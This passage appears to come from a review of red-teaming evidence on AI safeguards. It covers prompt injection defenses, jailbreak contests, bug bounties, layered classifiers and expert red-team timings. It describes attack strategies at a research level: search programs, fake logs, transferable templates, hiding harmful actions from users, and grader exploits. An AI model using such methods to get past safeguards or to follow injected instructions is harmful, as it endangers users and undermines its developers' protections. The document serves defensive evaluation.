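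He et al. propose their own defense, RETA, which trains a model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. The training attacks come from a program that earns extra reward for new strategies, to avoid the repetition that spoiled the experiment with RL-Hammer. Against RETA, the six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Those averages overstate the evidence for RETA because several of the attacks were weak. The six attacks succeeded against the undefended Llama model only 14.2% of the time on average. The evolutionary search is a better test, succeeding against the undefended Qwen model 57.5% of the time and against RETA 7.5% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model with at most 200 attempts per case, whereas Nasr's team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed up to 800.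 In some of the remaining failures, the RETA model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but still carried it out.

### Whether the results apply to misuse safeguards

The twelve defenses that Nasr's team broke weren't a random sample of published defenses, and the team left out one group on purpose, so breaking all twelve doesn't mean that every defense will fail. The three studies also overlap on He's seven repeats, the Protect AI detector, and Prompt Sandwiching, a version of which Zhan's team tested. The studies do show that a defense can do very well on static attacks and still be easy to break, and a few clear cases would have been enough for that.

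The evolutionary search used at most 800 queries per scenario, so the result does not depend on enormous computing power. A determined attacker could send that many queries if nobody stopped him.

The bigger difficulty is that most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. Nasr's team tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other two studies tested no jailbreak defenses. The rest of the jailbreak evidence in this group comes from the attacks on activations. The human jailbreaks that Li and colleagues collected support the same conclusion, but they too targeted individual defenses.

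The reasons for failure probably carry over to jailbreak defenses that use the same methods. A model trained to refuse known jailbreaks, or a classifier trained on them, has the same problem as MetaSecAlign and PromptGuard. Jailbreakers also have more freedom, since they control the whole request, while someone who plants an injection controls only part of what the model reads.

Misuse safeguards have some advantages, though. An injected request to email a colleague is harmless out of context, but detailed instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous in almost any conversation. An output classifier can look for those instructions in the reply, even if the question seemed innocent. The attacker may try to disguise the reply too, but it still has to contain information they can use.

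Refusing is also a better option against jailbreaks than against prompt injections. He and colleagues point out that an agent facing an injection has to reject the attacker's instruction and still finish the user's task. A system that suspects a jailbreak can end the conversation, and if it is right, no legitimate user loses anything. The developer can also suspend the attacker's account, whereas the attackers in these studies could fail hundreds of times without consequences.

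The results are still a good reason to doubt a company's claims about its safeguards when its only evidence is static tests, especially if the safeguards are mainly refusal training or a single classifier.

### Restricting what an agent can do

Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defenses that includes CaMeL, a 2025 defense that plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted material. They skipped these defenses because the team's attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios it had chosen.

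Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a meeting in an email and add it to a calendar. A system of this kind makes its plan from the user's request alone: open the email, extract the date, create the entry. If the email also tells the assistant to forward private documents, the assistant won't do it, because the email can't add steps to the plan. Rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker, since the defense doesn't depend on recognizing attacks. The attacker could still put a false date in the email, and the assistant would add it to the calendar.

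This protection limits what the assistant can do. If the user asks it to deal with whatever an email requests, it can't plan its actions without reading the email. Nasr and colleagues say that such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. They excluded these defenses from their tests because current benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison. In some tasks the advance plan makes the injection irrelevant, and in others it keeps the agent from using information it needs. A fair test would require tasks in which the agent has to act on untrusted content without obeying instructions hidden in it.

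CaMeL works because the user is trustworthy and the attacker is someone else. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so a plan based on the user's request would serve the attacker. RETA has the same limitation, since it checks whether each action follows from the user's request.

Developers can still set limits that hold whatever the user writes. An assistant without a tool for transferring money can't transfer any. Such limits are useful when the harm requires an action, but when the answer itself is harmful, the equivalent would be a model without the dangerous knowledge. Removing that knowledge after training has a poor record, and Nasr and colleagues list these "unlearning" methods among the defenses that later attacks have broken. Leaving the material out of the training data might work better, because no rewording can retrieve what a model never learned. But biologists who legitimately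 need the material would lose access too, and a capable model might be able to infer some of it from the remaining data.

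## Human attackers in contests and expert teams

In most areas of computer security, people find new attacks with the help of software. Nasr and colleagues describe image classifiers as an exception, because simple programs broke their defenses far more reliably than any person could. Language models seem closer to the usual pattern, since people succeeded in scenarios where the team's automated search had failed.

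### What people add to automated search

A search program improves whatever score its designer chose, while a person can work out what a defense is meant to detect and notice that the score is wrong. Tramèr's team did this when attacking the defense proposed in "The Odds are Odd".

People can also change what a request appears to be. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes successful attacks that imitated a change in the operator's rules, the model's own earlier reasoning, or the start of a new session. A program that replaces one word at a time is unlikely to turn an ordinary request into any of these. A language model can make such changes too, and Nasr's search program tried fake system logs, many file formats and several languages. But every strategy Nasr's team noticed was already in the literature or on the internet.

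A person who finds an attack that works on one target can adapt it for the next. In a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine of the 13 models. A program that starts its search afresh on every scenario can't build on earlier successes in this way, though some newer programs store lessons from earlier attacks.

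### The contest against five defenses

More than 500 people took part in the online contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. In each challenge, participants wrote the injected text for one AgentDojo scenario. For each of five defenses, the organizers ran one challenge with the defense and one without it, on several models. They hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defense might be present.

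Participants could only learn from the system's responses, so the contest can't show how much people gain from studying a defense. Nasr's team recommends that companies testing their own systems give human attackers the details of any defense.

The seven best participants won between $250 and $8,000. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, which others could take by finding a shorter one. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 123 against filters in the strictest setting, and 69 against MELON. These totals don't measure the defenses' relative strength, because they depend on how many people attempted each challenge and how often.

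The success rate per submission is hard to interpret too. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model with results for all five defenses:

| Defense | Success rate without the defense | Success rate with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Protect AI | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% |

In three of the five comparisons, attacks succeeded more often with the defense in place. Protect AI and PromptGuard only remove suspicious text, so they probably didn't make the agent easier to attack. More likely, the people who attacked the two versions differed in skill, or some of them found a working attack in one version and reused it in the other, so the success rate depends on the attackers as well as the defense.

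### A crowd compared with one program

Nasr's team compared people with its search program on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them and people in 100%, but the team counted a scenario as a human success if any participant succeeded. Up to several hundred people could have tried a given scenario, whereas the program had a single run.

Pooling results in this way has a large effect. If each of $N$ people has an independent chance $q$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

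$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. A crowd in which almost everyone fails can therefore get a nearly perfect pooled result. Pooling would help the program too. If every run had an independent 69% chance, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because a scenario in which one run fails will probably be hard for the others.

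Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. This comparison is rough because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. A large crowd beat one run of one program, but the results don't show that a skilled person usually would.

The pooled figure is still more useful for a company with a public service, because the company also faces many attackers and may suffer if just one of them finds a jailbreak and shares it.

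Other data seem to favor automation. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a practice site owned by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But users chose their own methods, and someone who can write an attack program may be a better attacker anyway.

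The way Mulla's team sorted the sessions probably widened the gap. The team first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who soon gave up counted as manual failures. Manual attackers who succeeded were often faster than automated ones. A fair test would randomly assign people of similar skill to each method and give them equal time.

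### Expert teams and the benchmark's own attacks

Companies and governments also use teams of experts, who can spend longer on one system than most contest participants would. One of the clearest results comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute.

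CAISI tested an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously tested attacks much better than the version before it. Red-teamers from CAISI and the British AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the agent using a random selection of user tasks from AgentDojo's office environment, and measured the results on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack supplied with the benchmark.

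The team tested on separate tasks, so the 81% can't come from fitting the attack to a few cases. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which cover travel, banking and workplace chat. This suggests an attacker may not need to know much about the environment where a company uses the model.

The gap between 11% and 81% shows how badly testing with the old attacks underestimated the risk. CAISI didn't run an automated search for comparison, so the gap doesn't show that people are better than programs at finding attacks. It also didn't publish how many people took part or how many hours they spent, so the result can't be used to estimate how hard the model was to attack.

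### Attacks that transfer between models

Zou and colleagues describe a much larger contest than Nasr's. Between March 8 and April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, for prizes totaling $171,800. The AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. In one of the 44 scenarios, participants tried to get a medical assistant with access to 100 patients' records to reveal another patient's information. AI judges made the initial decisions, and participants could appeal them to human experts.

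Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every type of behavior in the contest. Zou and colleagues also report success rates per session, which were 5.7% when the attacker talked to the agent directly and 27.1% when the attack was in material the agent read. Direct attacks are closer to jailbreaks, so this difference is another reason not to apply prompt injection percentages to jailbreaks. However, the two groups of attacks had partly different goals, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

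The team then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same company often had the same weaknesses. One template, which could be reused by inserting a new harmful request, worked for 58% of the behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Zou's team also turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Most models failed on nearly all behaviors within 10 to 100 attacks. A fixed set can therefore be a hard test while its attacks are new and come from skilled people. The team planned to keep the leaderboard private and add attacks from future contests to prevent developers from fitting their models to the benchmark.

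In the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. To succeed, they usually had to get the agent to take a harmful action and then hide it from the user in its reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

How well attacks transferred between models depended heavily on which model they had first beaten. When the team reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, they worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5. If a developer collects attacks on a weak open model and replays them on a stronger one, the score will look reassuring but provide very little evidence that the stronger model is secure.

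CAISI, which helped with the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are particularly useful for testing models that already resist known static attacks.

### Uneven skill and effort

Skill varies widely among the people who enter these contests. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that about 98% of the 217 active players in one contest solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. On Crucible, 41% of users never solved anything, and one user made 37,698 attempts. The 50 most active participants in Dziemian's contest accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results might have been quite different if a few of them had not taken part.

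A contest is hard to repeat because everyone who took part has learned from it, so the organizers can't bring back the same people with the same knowledge. Participants also learn during a contest. Zou and colleagues warn that attacks on OpenAI's o3 model may have succeeded more often because it was added to their contest late, after people had already practiced on other models.

Individual attacks are also unreliable. Dziemian's team evaluated most attacks only once, and when it reran some of the successful ones on the same models, many failed. Saving the text of an attack and testing it many times measures only that attack, not how easily the same people could find another.

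Prizes also influence what people work on. Nasr's scoring rewarded short attacks, so a participant who had already succeeded could earn more by shortening that attack than by trying a harder challenge. Zou's contest rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first. Counting successes encourages people to concentrate on easy targets, while a prize for the first success makes an unbroken target more attractive. Organizers can reduce some of this bias by hiding the models' names, as all three contests did, but participants soon discover which anonymous model is easiest.

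### When nobody succeeds

If no attack succeeds in a contest, the defense may be strong, or the people who could have broken it may have spent their time elsewhere. The prize money in the contests of Zou and Dziemian came to about $86 per participant. Most people presumably won much less, though some probably took part for practice or reputation. Someone who wants to sell a jailbreak or build a weapon may be willing to work much harder.

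A contest can collect many attempts in total but few against each target. Participants in Dziemian's contest never broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios included in the main results. They made about 12,000 attempts on the model, an average of about 320 per scenario, which is fewer than the 800 queries that Nasr's program could make in a single run. Successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of working attacks when the contest ended.

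The number of attempts may also overstate the effort. In a bounty program for Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against jailbreaks, the organizers counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their requests blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that other users might not have been red teaming.

As with automated attacks, testing an undefended version of the same system helps show whether a low success rate reflects a strong defense or weak attackers. In Nasr's contest, the success rate against GPT-5 was 0.0% both with and without the Protect AI detector, so the result with the detector is not evidence that it stopped any attacks.

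## Tests of deployed safeguards with several layers

Most of the re-tests described so far targeted one layer at a time, but companies that worry about misuse for weapons or cyberattacks usually combine several layers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it protects its GPT-6 Astra model by training it to refuse, running classifiers alongside it, and working offline to detect and disrupt misuse. As in the system that Clymer and colleagues describe, each layer can catch misuse that the others miss. OpenAI also treats higher-risk accounts more cautiously, so a tester may get different results from a new account than from one OpenAI has already flagged.

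### Why testing one layer alone misleads

Suppose a trained model and a classifier each stop 90% of attacks when tested separately. It is tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. But the share that gets past both is:

$$P(\text{past both}) = P(\text{past model}) \times P(\text{past classifier} \mid \text{past model})$$

Testing each layer separately doesn't measure how often both miss the same attack. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, anywhere from none to 10% could get through both, depending on how much their misses overlap. An adaptive attacker will look for the attacks that both layers miss.

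*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, measures how much the company's own safeguard layers overlap by comparing two classifiers and a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. The two classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe's mistakes were more independent. Pairing the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no extra compute to run.

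Testing one layer alone can also make a system look weaker than it is. If an attacker disguises a request heavily enough to get it past a classifier, the model may answer it badly. The same researchers tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, using graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, while guessing would score about 25%. Both attacks would have counted as complete successes in a test of the classifier alone. The researchers find the gap between the two attacks worrying, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

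### A bounty on the first prototype

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because a written set of rules, the constitution, defines what they should allow and block. A language model uses the rules to write example requests and replies. The developers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak styles, then train the classifiers on the result. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's input, and a second scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off.

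In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype safeguard that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and described the system's architecture to them. About 183 of them were active. The top reward, $15,000, was for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten harmful questions. Each answer needed at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

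None of the 113 reports achieved this. Nine reached the required detail on more than six questions. When the team demanded full detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, which may have inflated it.

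The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it unusable as a product. The result showed that this kind of defense could withstand a lot of effort, but not that a usable version could, since a filter that blocks so much ought to be hard to get past.

The bounty also exposed problems outside the classifiers. One report seemed to be a universal jailbreak until the team found a mistake in its own software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of a reply after the output classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this. Other participants got high scores by exploiting the grading, for example with very long replies full of loosely related technical detail. Results also depended on the question, with more than 30 reports succeeding on the easiest and only four on the hardest.

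Sharma's team later replayed a random 10% of the participants' prompts against versions of the system with some layers removed.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | About 14% |
| Trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Trained model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers provided nearly all the protection in this replay. But participants had written these prompts to get past the whole system, and most failed even on the model without safety training, probably because people had changed the questions so much. For the smaller configurations, the replay is a static test, so it doesn't show how the input classifier would perform against people who were attacking it alone and could adjust to it.

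### The 10,000 synthetic prompts

The team then built a version that people could use, covering chemical weapons. It tested this version on jailbreak prompts it generated by combining published techniques, new ones from its own red teaming, and text transformations. Anthropic (2025), in a post about the research, reports that 10,000 such prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

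The 86% and the table's 14% probably differ mostly because they come from different prompts. Both describe a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to refuse and left without classifiers. The 86% comes from synthetic prompts, and the team had thrown out those that didn't work on a model without safety training. A similar filter would have left only about 16% of the bounty prompts, raising the trained model's 14% to roughly 14/16, or 88%. With both classifiers, the filtered bounty figure would be about 3%, close to the 4.4% for the synthetic prompts. Attack success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the attacks could have worked on an undefended model.

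This was a demanding test for a static one. Some of the prompts were designed to get past classifiers, and 5,681 of them used techniques that the team had kept out of the training data. The system refused over 95% of these held-out prompts. However, the team had set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, so the score may partly reflect that tuning. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, which the team took as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks. The bounty participants never attacked this version. The one they did attack survived but was impractical to run, so at this point Anthropic had not shown that a practical system could withstand human attackers.

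### The public demonstration

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight. Anthropic accepted one participant's method as a universal jailbreak and considered another's borderline.

Anthropic estimates the effort at about 3,700 hours, counting only the 339 people who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people tried the system and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so the money, as well as practice, may have contributed to the later successes.

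The bounty found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours and the demonstration found one in 3,700 hours, but these results are statistically compatible. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 hours is consistent with a true rate of up to one per 1,000 hours, which is higher than the demonstration's rate. This calculation treats every hour as equally likely to succeed, which is a crude assumption when attackers' skill varies so much, but it shows how little the bounty had ruled out.

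The demonstration favored the attackers in two ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone actually misusing the model would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix any weaknesses it found. The demonstration therefore tested the model and its classifiers but not account monitoring or rapid repair.

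### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking their own system and found that the original output classifier could miss a harmful reply that looked benign out of context, because it received the reply but not the request. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that takes both as input. Because this used a lot of compute, they next added a classifier that used less compute to screen all traffic first. In the final version, a probe does the screening and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

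The table shows what paid red-teamers found in each version. A high-risk jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A universal jailbreak got answers to all eight.

| Version | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks among them | Computing cost relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% |
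| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% |

The four universal jailbreaks against the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, by the red-teamers' estimates, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, this version flagged 0.05% of queries.

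Anthropic's researchers describe the final version as the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. At the two-stage version's rate, that chance would be almost 50%. There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the oldest, since together they had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate. However, the protected models and some of the questions and rewards also changed between tests. The reduction in cost is much clearer than the gain in robustness.

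A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that other attackers find. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage version found none in 569,000 queries, but a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that expert red-teamers outside the program found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version's clean result comes from the same kind of bounty, so it could be misleading too.

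In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack was developed over months and run from accounts exempt from bans. The paper advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

### How long experts need

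The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards at several companies, with access that ordinary users don't have. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the information these jailbreaks produced was nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards.

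The second system took about 40 times as long to break as the first (seven hours versus 10 minutes), but the difficulty of inventing an attack may have risen by much less. The experts had to develop a new attack for the second system, whereas for the first they found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the work of discovering it. The comparison is still fair for someone who only wants to use a jailbreak, since no public attack seems to have been good enough for the second system.

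Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". He leads the AISI red team, whose methods have improved along with the defenses, so an hour of its work in 2025 may achieve more than an hour in 2024. His figures also show uneven progress. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours.

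Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. AISI's evidence comes from a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. Scores on a science benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the models' resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). However, the contest measured the success of individual attacks on agents, not the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker monitoring model can't interpret its output.

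In May 2026, The Indian Express carried a New York Times report that AISI had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The report appears to describe AISI's test of GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

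The seven-hour figure was for biology and the six-hour figure is for hacking, so the difference doesn't show a decline. If GPT-5.5 had been as poorly defended outside biology as the model Davies described, breaking its safeguards would have taken minutes. The six hours may therefore mean that OpenAI had extended strong safeguards to a second area, though a single test can't establish a trend. AISI's blog lists no later post announcing a newer figure.

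### What OpenAI reports about its 2026 models

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The figure shows a serious effort, but outsiders can't infer from it how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find. OpenAI also says that when people report jailbreaks, it reproduces them, changes the safeguards and tests again.

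OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in one layer, the model's refusals. It can't be compared with AISI's result for GPT-5.5, because AISI was trying to get past all the safeguards at once. OpenAI had also strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 59% refusal rate doesn't mean that 41% of these attacks would have worked on that model in normal use.

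OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes two further kinds of test. One checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work, which is a sensible use of a fixed set. The other is new automated red teaming with OpenAI's latest attackers. OpenAI concludes that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is plausible, but OpenAI largely designed and ran the tests itself.

### Whether the extra cost matters

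A pessimist can point out that AISI has jailbroken every system it tested, including those with the strongest defenses. An expert could do the seven hours of work in one day, then reuse or share the jailbreak.

The case for optimism rests on who the attacker is. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Sharma and colleagues also argue that a safeguard can be useful even if it sometimes fails, because making a weapon takes many steps. In a simplified model, they assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step with a probability of 60%, the share of questions that their most successful participant answered. If there are $N$ independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every one is:

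$$0.6^N$$

For ten steps this is about 0.6%. The calculation underestimates the attacker's chances, since an attacker who fails at one step can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. It also doesn't apply to an attacker with a universal jailbreak, which works at nearly every step. This is why Anthropic's tests focus on universal jailbreaks and treat an occasional harmful answer as less serious.

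The greater effort now needed to break safeguards probably protects against novices who work alone, at least in biology and at the companies that have invested most. It protects much less against a skilled group, or against a novice who can get a working jailbreak from one. In those cases, a lot depends on how quickly the developer notices the jailbreak and fixes the weakness, and neither a bounty with fixed classifiers nor a count of expert hours measures that speed.

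AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, but it argues that strong defenses on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare. The delay may be short. In 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off its classifiers.

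## What the attacker is told and allowed to see

The government red-teamers who tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards had information that ordinary customers never get. Researchers often use "access" for three different things: what the attacker knows about the defense's design, whether he can get at the internals of the model and its filters, and what he learns from each attempt.

### Knowledge, internals and feedback

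Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot. Each row of the table compares two attackers who differ in only one respect.

| What differs | Attacker with less | Attacker with more | What both have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the design | Doesn't know there is a filter | Has read how the filter works | No weights; the live system shows only whether it blocked a message |
| Access to internals | Has no weights | Has the filter's weights and can compute gradients | A description of the filter; the live system shows only whether it blocked a message |
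| Feedback per attempt | Sees only whether the system blocked the message | Also sees the filter's numerical score | A description of the filter; no weights |

The three can overlap. An attacker with the filter's weights can run a private copy and read as many scores as he likes. An attacker who sees only scores can tell that an attempt came close, but has to find out by trial and error which change would help.

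Real tests combine the three in different ways. Participants in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran had plenty of feedback, because they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, but they had no knowledge of the design and didn't know a defense might be present. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who knew how the developers had trained a detector but had no access to the trained version.

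Labels such as white-box and black-box don't capture some of these differences. Nasr and colleagues define them by the internals and feedback the attacker can see, which leaves open whether the attacker has read about the defense. Two tests with the same label can therefore give quite different results, as happened with MELON.

### What knowledge added against MELON

Nasr and colleagues ran their search program against MELON, a defense that runs the agent a second time on a harmless summarizing task and looks for repeated tool calls. With an agent that used Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no description of MELON and in 95% when it had full knowledge of the paper and the code.

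The uninformed attacker found injections that happened to affect the agent only while it was doing the user's real task. The informed attacker knew about the second run and quickly began writing injections meant to affect the two runs differently.

Without any defense, the search succeeded in every scenario. A tester who didn't know the design would therefore have concluded that MELON stops this attacker in 24% of scenarios, while an informed tester would have found 5%. MELON also didn't slow the informed attacker much. When the search succeeded, it needed a median of 13 queries, compared with 14 against the undefended model.

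The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the attacker's knowledge, because the search method, agent and defense were the same. Chance could still explain part of the difference, since the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. If the benchmark's 80 scenarios count as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the 19-point gain runs from about 8 to 29 points. Knowledge very probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

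It is also unclear which knowledge mattered. The informed attacker had both the paper and the code, but a single sentence about the second run might have been enough.

The gain is probably larger for MELON than it would be for many other defenses, because MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing what the agent does in the second run. The attacks that beat Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were of the same kinds that worked without those defenses, so reading about the defenses might have added very little. The attacker also has to be able to use the information. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues had AI agents attack image defenses, giving the agents the paper that described the defense didn't help.

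The uninformed attacker still got a lot of feedback from the agent's responses. AgentDojo's fixed template, which uses no feedback, succeeded only 23% of the time against MELON with the same agent. The increase from 23% to 76% is much larger than the increase from 76% to 95%, but it reflects more attempts and better-written attacks as well as feedback. Jain and colleagues' small experiment is better evidence on feedback, because attackers with and without feedback had the same number of attempts.

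### What the institutes received

On the same day in September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with CAISI and AISI, the US and British institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both institutes' tests of several versions of Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes, among other things, AISI's tests of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July 2026, gives a more recent account of AISI's access.

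| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 (AISI) | OpenAI, 2026 (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the design | Architecture, known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules | Details of the safeguards, internal policy on biological misuse | Exact wording of the policy |
| Feedback per attempt | Live classifier scores | Written reasoning of the monitoring models | Written reasoning of the monitoring model, live classifier labels |
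| Special versions of the system | Prototypes; versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected | Prototypes; models with some guardrails removed; individual safeguards switched off | Not reported |
| Exemption from account bans | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided tools and safeguard details that weren't public.

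Some kinds of feedback in the table are more useful than others. A tester learns more from a classifier's score than from its label. A monitoring model's written reasoning can reveal which part of the message aroused suspicion, and the tester can then change that part.

Special versions of the system also help testers. Anthropic explains that testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger protection, which gave them some early successes to build on. Unrestricted models helped them measure how harmful an answer was. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that AISI could examine individual parts of the system.

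Anthropic communicated with the testers daily during critical phases. OpenAI met AISI about once a week and built special configurations in response to its results.

None of these accounts mentions giving an institute the weights or gradients of a closed model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that external evaluators haven't yet tried white-box access on closed models, although it has proved the most useful kind of access for finding vulnerabilities in open models. The institutes' known advantages over ordinary attackers are therefore mostly knowledge, feedback and special versions of the system.

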